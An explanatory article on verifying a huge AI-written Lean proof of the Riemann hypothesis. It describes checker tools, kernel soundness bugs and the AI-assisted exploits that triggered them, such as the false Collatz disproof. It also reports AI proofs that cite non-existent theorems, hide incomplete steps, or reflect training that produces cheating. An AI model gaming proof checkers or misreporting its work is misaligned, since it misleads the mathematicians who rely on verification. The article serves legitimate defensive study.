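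Up to Lean 4.28, the axioms used for native evaluation had a few fixed names, so a checker could easily allow or forbid them. Newer versions create separate axioms for each theorem that uses native evaluation. The documentation for Axiom Math's checking service, *verify proof*, explains how to allow them all with a name pattern but advises against doing this with untrusted code, since someone could give a harmful axiom a matching name. Forbidding native evaluation altogether is safer for an untrusted proof.

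The Riemann proof passed this step. Sutherland found that its five headline theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Everything the proof had loaded contained 15 axioms, all from Lean's core. Volunteers also searched the source text for `sorry` and found none, though this is weaker evidence because code can create an unfinished step without containing the word.

Even the axiom list is provisional at this stage, because the command that prints it runs inside Lean after the untrusted code has loaded, and that code may have had a chance to interfere.

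### Replaying the proof through the kernel

When Lean compiles a module, it stores the resulting definitions, theorems and proofs in a file. The tool lean4checker reads these files and sends each proof to the kernel again. If the code recorded a theorem without a kernel check, the replay exposes it. The replay also catches some unintentional bugs in Lean, such as mistakes in how it handles several proofs at once.

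The tool can check modules separately, which makes very large projects manageable. The Lean developer Mario Carneiro explains why this is sound in *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025). A successful check of one module shows that its contents are correct if its imports are. If every module passes, starting with those that have no unchecked imports, the whole project is correct. Sutherland ran the current version of the tool, leanchecker, on the Riemann proof. By about 18:17 UTC it had replayed all 175,187 modules without rejecting any.

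Replaying does not check what the theorem means or whether the compiled files are validly formatted. These files contain memory addresses that Lean follows without checking, so a specially built file could be used to attack the program that reads it.

### Exporting the proof as inert data

The next step converts the proof into plain data, so that a checker can read it without running any of the proof writer's code. The tool lean4export writes out every definition, statement and proof in a simple format, without the notation or programs that produced them.

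The exporter has to read the compiled files, and a malformed file could compromise it, so Comparator runs the exporter in a sandbox too. A compromised exporter could still write false data, but this would not help an attacker much, because the checker examines whatever data it receives. If the data contains a valid proof of the right statement, the theorem is true wherever the data came from.

The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. Sutherland published it with a *hash*, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if any of them change. Anyone who compiles the code can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same proof. By the next day, dozens of people had reported compiling the code and getting the same export.

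### Matching the proof to a trusted statement

It remains to show that the exported proof is a proof of the intended theorem. Comparator, which the Lean FRO (the organisation that develops Lean) built for this purpose, takes two files. The *challenge* contains the trusted statement, with `sorry` in place of its proof, and the *solution* contains the untrusted proof. According to the tool's documentation, *Comparator*, it works in this order:

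1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox and exports it.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, along with every definition on which the statement relies.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
5. It replays the whole solution through the Lean kernel.

The comparison in step 3 includes every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. For the Riemann hypothesis, it covers the zeta function, the complex numbers used to define it, the real numbers used to define those, and so on to Lean's most basic definitions. If the solution had redefined ≤ as in the earlier example, and the statement used it, the two exports would differ and Comparator would reject the proof.

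The comparison also covers definitions that the kernel treats specially, even if the statement doesn't use them. For instance, the kernel has built-in shortcuts for arithmetic on natural numbers, which are valid only if addition has its usual definition.

Comparator matches two definitions only if they are written identically, so it rejects a solution that states the theorem in a different but equivalent way. The proof writer can easily fix such a false rejection by adding a short proof of the theorem in the challenge's wording.

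The guarantee holds only if the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox is secure, and the kernel is correct. It also requires that nobody has already compiled the solution on the same machine, because doing so might have altered the challenge file.

When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, a person has to look at the answer. For example, a challenge to decide whether a conjecture is true might leave a blank for "true" or "false" and ask for a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to whatever goes in the blank. A solution can fill the blank with the conjecture itself. The proof is then trivial, since every statement is equivalent to itself, and Comparator accepts it even though it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true.

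A proof that arrives without a challenge is harder to check. Rute suggested that software could extract the challenge from the proof writer's own files. Henrik Böving, who was developing Comparator, thought this could easily go wrong, because the method assumes that the challenge is trustworthy. As an alternative, Rute suggested writing the statement again independently and using the existing proof to prove the new version.

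For the Riemann hypothesis, this was simple because Mathlib already had a definition. It matches the usual wording, except that it also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is infinite and Lean returns a default value. Volunteers wrote a challenge that imports only Mathlib. With its dependencies, it contained 51,692 declarations and took up 0.35 GB, less than 1% of the size of the exported proof.

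### lean4checker, SafeVerify and Comparator

Before Comparator existed, the most thorough tool for this job was SafeVerify, by a developer who goes by GasStationManager. It also compares an untrusted file with a trusted one. Its documentation, *SafeVerify*, says that it works on files the user has already compiled and recommends a sandbox for compiling them. The three tools differ as follows:

| | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
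|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the statement with a trusted version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restricts the axioms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replays imported files | Optional | No | Yes |
| Compiles the code in a sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| Reads the proof as | Compiled files | Compiled files | Exported data |

The row on imported files matters most for large projects. SafeVerify replays the file it receives but does not check that file's imports. In the Riemann proof, the file with the five headline theorems only cites results from other modules, so replaying it alone would have checked almost nothing. Before Comparator was available, Rute proposed running lean4checker on the whole project and then using SafeVerify to compare the statements.

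SafeVerify is still useful for single-file proofs, and its documentation describes versions for checking the published solutions of several AI provers. SafeVerify rejects any proof that uses native evaluation, but another tool can sometimes replace those steps with explicit proofs first.

In 2025 Böving reported that Comparator needed 20 seconds on one processor core to check a solution to an Erdős problem. This is fast enough for a final check, but Böving guessed that a system in training would need an answer within about a second. Rute and others wanted a faster version that trusts Mathlib instead of rechecking it. One participant, Niels Voss, asked that any such version have a different name so that nobody could confuse a pass from it with a pass from the full tool.

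### Running independently written kernels

All the steps so far rely on Lean's official kernel. Exported data makes it easy to add other kernels, because any program that can read the format can check the proof. If two kernels must accept the proof, an error can get through only if both fail to catch it.

Lean has shipped with four additional kernels since version 4.35, as reported by de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A single command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs all of them, together with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption. The four are quite different:

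- nanoda is an independent kernel in the programming language Rust, by Chris Bailey.
- lean4lean, by Carneiro, is in Lean and closely follows the official kernel.
- con-leche is also in Lean. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, as long as the set theory used in that proof is consistent.
- con-ron is a Rust translation of con-leche, with a formal proof that it follows the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler that affected con-leche would be unlikely to affect con-ron as well.

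Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra kernels are worth the trouble, because no independent checker is known to have caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In July 2026, a false proof got past both the official kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that the proof needed a separate bug in each and concludes that a second kernel still helps if both are up to date.

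For the Riemann proof, nanoda accepted the full export after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. con-leche accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. The count exceeds the number of theorems Claude wrote because the export includes the parts of Mathlib the proof uses, and Lean generates many small declarations automatically.

lean4lean worked through the compiled modules instead of the export. It accepted 175,182 of them with its normal settings. In the other five, it reached a limit on the number of steps it may take. These modules ask the kernel to carry out long calculations, and all five passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

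### Declining is not rejecting

A checker can accept a proof, reject it because some step breaks a logical rule, or stop without a verdict. The five lean4lean modules at first ended without a verdict, and so did some other runs.

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 could not check the Riemann proof because they did not support one of its definitions, a *reflexive inductive type*. In such a type, an object can be built from infinitely many smaller objects of the same kind, like a tree whose branches each split into infinitely many others. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof. The copy of lean4lean that came with Lean 4.36 could not read the proof because Alpöge had used Lean 4.33 and the core library had changed since then.

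No checker found an invalid step in any of these cases, so they aren't evidence against the proof. They aren't evidence for it either, so a count of successful checks should leave them out. Changing a step limit until a checker accepts the proof is harmless, because the limit controls only how long the checker may work, not which steps it allows. Changing the checker's version requires more care, because a new version could contain a new mistake. The formal proof that con-leche is correct reduces that concern for con-leche.

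No checker rejected the Riemann proof. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a fault, and nobody should rely on the proof until someone finds out which.

### What happened to the unfinished runs

When Sutherland last updated the log, at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, the normal and "paranoid" versions of the official kernel's check of the full export were still running. The complete Comparator run had passed the comparison of statements and the axiom check but was still replaying the proof.

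The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered yes to the four questions Buzzard had published nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. They wrote that several checkers had accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and others by third parties.

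Maier agrees that nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron had accepted the proof by the morning of 22 November, but reports that the official kernel had still not finished checking the full export and that Comparator had not finished its replay. Someone else's run may have finished before the joint statement, or the statement may refer to the earlier replay of the compiled modules, which also used the official kernel.

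The disagreement makes little difference to how far the proof can be trusted. The official kernel had accepted all 175,187 modules by the evening of 20 November, and independent kernels had accepted the export. According to Maier, the official kernel's result on the exported copy was missing. That result would mainly guard against a malformed compiled file that had caused a wrong result in the first replay, and the other kernels' runs on the export already guard against that.

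Further evidence comes from *Robin's inequality*, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis: for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof of the connection, and that the resulting proof of Robin's inequality passed a complete Comparator run. The inequality's statement uses only divisors, logarithms and a constant, so a subtle mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would not have affected it.

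Some of the checking depends on the same AI system as the proof. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks. This would be a serious weakness if there were no other evidence, but the official kernel has checked con-leche's correctness proof, Bailey's nanoda separately accepted the Riemann proof, and dozens of other people compiled the code.

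### What the check certified

The joint statement certifies that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. The release also contains four more theorems, including the same hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are relatives of the zeta function, and mathematicians use them to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. According to Sutherland's log, the kernels also accepted the four other theorems, and con-leche matched all five statements to the challenge.

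The statements of the four other theorems are definitions from the release itself, so someone has to read them to check their meaning, whereas experts had examined Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis long before this proof existed. News reports often said that Alpöge had proved the "generalised Riemann hypothesis", but that name can also cover Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions, which the release does not deal with.

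The code came without a readable proof. Alpöge and Claude had drafted one, but Alpöge decided not to publish it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. The note only outlines the ideas, and Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument. The 17 million lines of Lean contain no comments. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that publishing no prose proof at least avoids the problem Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work, where the Lean code disagreed with the published argument.

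### The cost of checking very large proofs

Compiling is usually the most demanding step. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told the company that it was impossible to say anything about the proof without seeing it compile. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled. Few mathematicians have access to such a machine, and Buzzard had to rely on the company whose work Buzzard was examining.

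Independent checks of an exported proof take less computation, because only one person has to compile the code. Sutherland estimates that anyone can run Comparator on the published Riemann export with about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory, which is still more than an ordinary laptop has, but a university department could easily provide it.

Speed depends mostly on whether the kernel can use many processors at once. nanoda's 28-minute run on 80 threads used up to 37 hours of processor time, while con-leche used about three and a half hours. Lean's official kernel uses a single thread, so checking a large proof can take many hours, which is why it took so long to check the export. Speed isn't a problem for ordinary work, since con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

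But formal proofs are growing quickly. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines. In October 2026, de Moura mentioned a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, that has more than 50 million lines. He also mentioned proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. The Riemann export takes up about 3.5 kilobytes per line of source code. At that rate, a billion lines would produce a 3.5-terabyte export, which every external kernel would have to reread in full after each change.

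De Moura writes that the current method does not scale to projects of that size. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and external kernels that recheck only what has changed.

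## Errors in the checking software itself

The final step of a formal check is done by a kernel, a program that can contain mistakes. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a checking program accept a proof of a false statement. Lean had a much-discussed one in the summer of 2026. On Xena, Buzzard describes two opposite reactions and thinks the truth is subtler than either. One is to keep assuming that any paper with Lean code must be correct. The other is to conclude that Lean probably has more such bugs, that AI systems will exploit them, and that a check in Lean therefore shows very little.

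### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Kumar produced it with the help of AI. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a proof checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and reportedly used the false proof to publicise the launch of a company that relies on Candle.

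According to de Moura, the proof exploited a gap in how the kernel handled *nested inductive types*, which describe objects that contain collections of smaller objects of the same kind, such as a tree in which every branching point holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler form, and it sometimes dropped a part before checking it. Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, does check that part, so an ordinary mistake in a file would not have triggered the bug. The false proof bypassed the front end and gave the definition directly to the kernel.

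Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's standard example of a statement that nobody should be able to prove. This showed that the disproof had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture, because anything follows from a contradiction. If 0 = 1, for example, multiplying both sides by n shows that every number n equals 0. The Lean developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug, and they released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that Comparator did not protect its users from the bug, so it would not have stopped this proof.

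The proof also passed a week-old version of the independent kernel nanoda. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug, it did not check a name in one kind of expression. The proof put an expression of this kind in the part that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the newest version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner's explanation is that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

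### Mistakes in the program and mistakes in the logic

De Moura stresses that the bug was in the program, not in Lean's logic. A programming mistake can take an hour to fix, and proofs that did not depend on it will still pass afterwards. A contradiction in the logic would be far more serious, because even a kernel with no bugs would then accept proofs of false statements.

There is good evidence that Lean's logic is sound. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro compared it with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, extended by the assumption that infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" infinite sizes exist, and showed that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino and Bresolin, 2026) proves the stronger result that Lean's logic and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets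 of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a correct kernel could accept a disproof of it only if the extended set theory could disprove it too.

### What AI-assisted searches have found

A search in March 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of falsehood in the proof assistant Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. These counts are a poor way to rank the systems because the Rocq search had more expert guidance. An error in Lean's kernel was also found soon afterwards.

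On 22 July, three days before Kumar published the Collatz proof, the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if hostile code was running in the same process. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such code already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

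After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes from these weeks, including the fixes for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Five of the changes fixed confirmed soundness bugs. Only two of these bugs, the Collatz bug and one other, could get a false proof past Comparator, and also running an up-to-date version of nanoda would have caught both.

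*Lean 4.34.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes three more ways to prove `False`, which Selsam found in August using OpenAI's internal models. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never confirms a wrong equality, but it can miss a true one, so it might confirm a = b and b = c but fail to confirm a = c. The kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups, so once it had confirmed the first two, it also treated a and c as equal. Its answer therefore depended on the order of earlier tests, and a specially built proof could use this inconsistency to prove `False`. The kernel now stores each pair separately.

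Another fault was in the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition. For some malformed expressions, the test returned "no" instead of rejecting them, and the kernel then skipped a later safeguard.

The third fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory once none remain. The counter had 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could push the counter past its limit and corrupt data that the kernel was using.

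Other faults were further from the kernel. Lean uses a library called GMP for arithmetic with very large numbers, and older versions of GMP have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the official portable Linux releases had used one of those older versions. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, Claude spent about 19 hours testing a Lean library for compressed files on unusual and malformed inputs. In nearly 106 million runs, it found a memory fault in Lean's runtime.

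Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault outside the kernel. While testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, the security company found that the logical definition and compiled version of a function for extracting part of a text could give different results. With an enormous starting position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Combining the two results proves that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and this contradiction gives a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor marked the theorem as proved, but the list of axioms showed an extra one because the proof needed native evaluation.

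These faults call for different safeguards:

| Fault | Where it was | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug | Official kernel | Running the kernel in a separate process, as Comparator does |
| Collatz bug | Official kernel | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| Equality test that depended on order | Official kernel | nanoda |
| Faulty test for propositions | Official kernel | Probably lean4lean, but not the nanoda of the time |
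| Overflowing counter | Runtime | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |
| Errors with very large numbers | GMP | Kernels that do not use GMP |
| Compiled code that disagreed with its definition | Lean's text functions | The list of axioms |

The Lean developers have dealt with all seven. Selsam's three August faults needed deliberately constructed input, and the Collatz bug could not be reached through ordinary source code, so a mathematician was very unlikely to run into them by accident. They matter when the writer of a proof might look for them.

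### How much a second kernel adds

The standard argument for using several kernels is that their error rates multiply. Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000. The chance that both accept the same false proof is the chance that the first accepts it, times the chance that the second does *given that the first has*. If their errors are independent, this is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

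Shared code can undo the benefit of a second kernel. Carneiro's lean4lean, for instance, adopted the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, including the Collatz bug. A proof that exploits a shared bug will pass both kernels, so the second check adds nothing.

Nanoda's bug, however, was unrelated to the official kernel's, and the Collatz proof still passed both kernels. The one-in-1,000 figure applies to false proofs written without regard to the kernels' weaknesses, but Kumar's proof was designed to exploit a bug in each. If a proof writer finds a bug in each kernel and can exploit both in one proof, both kernels will accept it, however rarely an ordinary false proof would trigger either bug.

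The risk depends on how likely the proof writer is to find a usable bug in every kernel at once. If, for example, it had a 10% chance with each kernel, independently, and could always combine the bugs it found, it would defeat one kernel 10% of the time, two kernels 1% of the time and four kernels 0.01% of the time. Extra kernels would therefore help a great deal. But the 1% chance of defeating two kernels is 10,000 times as high as one in a million, and it will rise if AI systems improve at finding bugs faster than developers can remove them.

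Even the assumption of independence looks doubtful. Of the three faults Selsam described in August, one also affected nanoda, which accepted the false proof based on the test for propositions. It rejected the false proofs based on the equality test and was immune to the overflowing counter. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they don't support a figure like one in 1,000.

De Moura still recommends using a second kernel, as long as both kernels are up to date. The public Comparator website now runs nanoda by default, and the developers follow changes to nanoda daily. They also maintain the Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of checkers and test cases that includes the Collatz exploit. Breitner reports that it had 36 checkers by December.

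In the summer's searches, the independent checker Nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam's first search found in the official kernel, and later the two exploits of the equality test. These results bear on Paulson's objection that no independent checker was known to have caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. However, people made those false proofs to test the software, not to offer them as real mathematics.

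### Keeping the kernel small

Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the problem starts earlier, with how much Lean puts into its kernel. He borrows a remark by Bertrand Russell, who compared postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to honest toil.

For example, a proof assistant could define the even numbers with a built-in rule for definitions like "0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2". The kernel would then have to implement the rule correctly for every definition anyone might write. The alternative is to define the even numbers using ordinary set theory. For any set X of numbers, let F(X) contain 0 and every n + 2 with n in X. The even numbers are the smallest set X for which F(X) = X, and one can prove from the basic axioms that this set exists. A mistake in the code that automates this construction can make the construction fail, but it can't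 produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step.

Isabelle handles inductive definitions and recursive functions this way. Lean and Rocq instead build inductive definitions into the kernel, and Rocq also builds in recursive functions. The Collatz bug was in Lean's built-in treatment of inductive definitions, and Paulson traces several soundness bugs in Rocq to its built-in treatment of recursive functions. Lean 4 also added "several kernel extensions" (Broekhoff 2025). Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

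Paulson also thinks Lean gains little by storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck, and compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the 1970s Robin Milner showed that a system doesn't need to keep proofs if the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem.

De Moura defends stored proofs on security grounds. After the Collatz case, some people suggested restricting the programs a Lean file can run, so that no file could give the kernel a malformed definition. De Moura replied that an attacker could get around this by writing the compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions on its own, in a separate process, which stored proofs make possible.

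This is a strong argument when the proof writer may be hostile, because Milner's method keeps the kernel in the same program as the code it has to guard against. It doesn't refute Paulson's point about size, since a small kernel could also check stored proofs in a separate process. The Lean developers seem to accept part of that point, as they are simplifying the logic that kernels have to implement, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models is a step towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler forms, which is close to what Paulson recommends. The tool caught both exploits of the equality test.

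Moving to another proof assistant is also little help to someone who has received a Lean proof, because HOL Light and HOL4 use a different logic and can't read it.

### Proving that a kernel is correct

A kernel is a program, so one can try to prove that it never accepts a false theorem. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, has such a proof. Paulson calls it the "ultimate" choice for soundness, but it can't check Lean proofs directly.

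Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do the same for Lean by formalising Lean's logic and proving that the kernel follows it. When the Collatz bug appeared, the proof did not yet cover inductive types, so it could not reveal that lean4lean also had the bug. De Moura writes that trying to finish this part would have exposed it. In October, he expected the work to be complete within a few months. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, a finished proof would also be good evidence that the official kernel's method is right, though not that its C++ code is free of mistakes.

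The first Lean kernel with a finished proof of this kind was con-leche. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. Each statement corresponds to a set, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory itself is inconsistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz bug. Con-leche is also no slower than the official kernel, and it executes about 31% fewer instructions to check all of Mathlib.

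The proof covers con-leche's source code, but the program that runs is compiled from it and depends on Lean's runtime, where Selsam found the overflowing counter. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, guards against faults in that runtime. Breitner used AI to write the translation and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that it matches con-leche's method.

The other gap is that Lean's official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's correctness. A soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have led it to accept a faulty proof. But the proof would have had to trigger the bug, which is unlikely to happen by accident, and anyone can check the same proof with other kernels.

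Verification also requires an exact description of the logic, but for Lean, that description has partly been whatever the official kernel accepts. When Lean's developers change the logic, Breitner has to make the same change in con-leche and repair its proof. That work could expose a mistake in the developers' change.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated proof would fool experts for two days. The one who thinks it will happen works in cybersecurity and formal verification. The other writes and reviews Lean programs for the Mathlib Initiative. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice.

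To count, the proof must appear within a year, claim a significant result and pass Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing it, and the flaw must still go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement.

The security specialist argues that companies are spending a lot of money training AI systems on formal proofs, that such training regularly produces systems that cheat, and that training with Lean will do the same. Experience in security also suggests that a creative enough attack can defeat any software, and people are bad at spotting attacks hidden in code.

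The Lean programmer agrees with much of this and expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but doubts that a cheat would stay hidden from experts for 48 hours. An exploit that gets past the kernel can usually be detected in another way. If someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean's front end rejects it. A program could repeat this test for every definition in a project and list the failures. Code that interferes with Lean has to use a few distinctive commands, which are easy to search for. Experts can also load the exported proof into a clean copy of Lean and examine it.

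The Collatz proof gives some support to both. It passed Comparator's kernel, and Gopinathan did not publish the short proof of `False` until three days later. But the security specialist concedes that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the exploit. A short exploit inside a very large project would be harder to find, and the Lean programmer worries about this too, because AI systems can now write 100 million lines of code.

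Con-leche became part of Lean in October, after the two had made their bet. This improves the Lean programmer's chances, at least against kernel bugs, but it does not address errors in the formal statement, which the Lean programmer admits to having considered less.

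## Expert refereeing of proofs written in prose

Many AI-written proofs exist only in prose, including those in more than half of the papers OpenAI published in October 2026. Someone who knows the field has to read them, much as a referee does for a journal, and decide whether to accept the argument, ask for repairs or reject it.

AI-written proofs offer fewer clues to their errors than students' proofs do. Students who are unsure of a step often become vague at that point, so the teacher knows where to look. An AI-written proof can be as fluent where it is wrong as where it is right. By June 2026, journal editors were already complaining about a flood of plausible AI-generated proofs with errors that mathematicians found hard to spot, according to The New York Times' *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026).

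### The First Proof tests

The most detailed public record of experts refereeing prose proofs written by AI systems comes from First Proof. In this project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have not yet published, so the systems can't find the answers online.

In February 2026, the organisers posted a first batch of ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. The FAS Current's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six. But there was no formal grading, only a message board for discussion. Some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, recall that one of OpenAI's attempts looked likely to be correct until experts and others criticised it.

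The organisers ran the second batch themselves. As Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe, they gave ten new problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem. Every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, and the AI solutions could run to 12. Each solution carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that referees didn't know which system had written it. Two or three referees read each one during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June, and the editors combined their reports into one of four grades:

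- *Essentially flawless* means that any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions* means that the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions* means that carrying out the strategy would take significant further work.
- *Reject* means that the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as a pass. To decide between minor and major revisions, referees asked whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct, comprehensible solution could not be graded lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

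| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The three university systems are *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times, for example to have one model check another's answer. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil has nine grades because a technical fault left it without an answer to Problem 6. Momus's developers reported faults that corrupted parts of its run, so its score may be too low.

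*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) ranks UCLA second and OpenAI third, although both had five passes. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these pass rates are out of date.

The editors describe disagreements between neighbouring grades. On Problem 1, one referee thought ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 was harder to grade. It cited two sources for a crucial claim that it presented as a known fact, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, but the editors finally rejected the solution.

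The test did not measure how often referees pass a wrong proof, because nobody had a more reliable verdict to compare theirs with. The referees also had an easier job than with an open problem, since the human authors had already found the answers. Momus tried to prove false statements on Problems 1 and 8, and anyone who knew the answers could reject those solutions quickly.

### Start with the hard step

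A referee eventually has to read every line, but can waste a lot of time by starting at the first. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. For example, one correct solution included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

A referee can check a proof more efficiently by first working out what makes the theorem difficult, then finding where the proof deals with that difficulty. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was generally clear and covered easy material at length. At the crucial step, however, ChatGPT vaguely asserted in a paragraph that the claim followed by standard arguments, which were not sufficient. On Problem 5, the UCLA system listed several conditions that would have given the desired conclusion but did not show that any of them held.

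The referee should also check that the final result answers the problem as posed. On Problem 4, the UCLA system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Some solutions include a statement that they are incomplete, but it can be easy to miss. Momus's answer to Problem 9 opened with a note that it was only partial, but much of the rest read as if it were complete.

A proof can receive the top grade without following the known human argument. All three referees gave that grade to ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, which used a different method from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result.

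### Check cited theorems against their sources

Next, the referee needs to find every outside theorem that the hard step uses in its source and compare its hypotheses and conclusion with the proof's version.

AI systems sometimes cite theorems that do not exist. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 attributed a "Quoted Theorem" to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such result. The theorem was essentially the statement that the problem asked for, so the rest of the proof was trivial. Similarly, Momus cited a paper for a definition in Problem 10, but the paper appeared before mathematicians had defined the concept in the generality the problem required.

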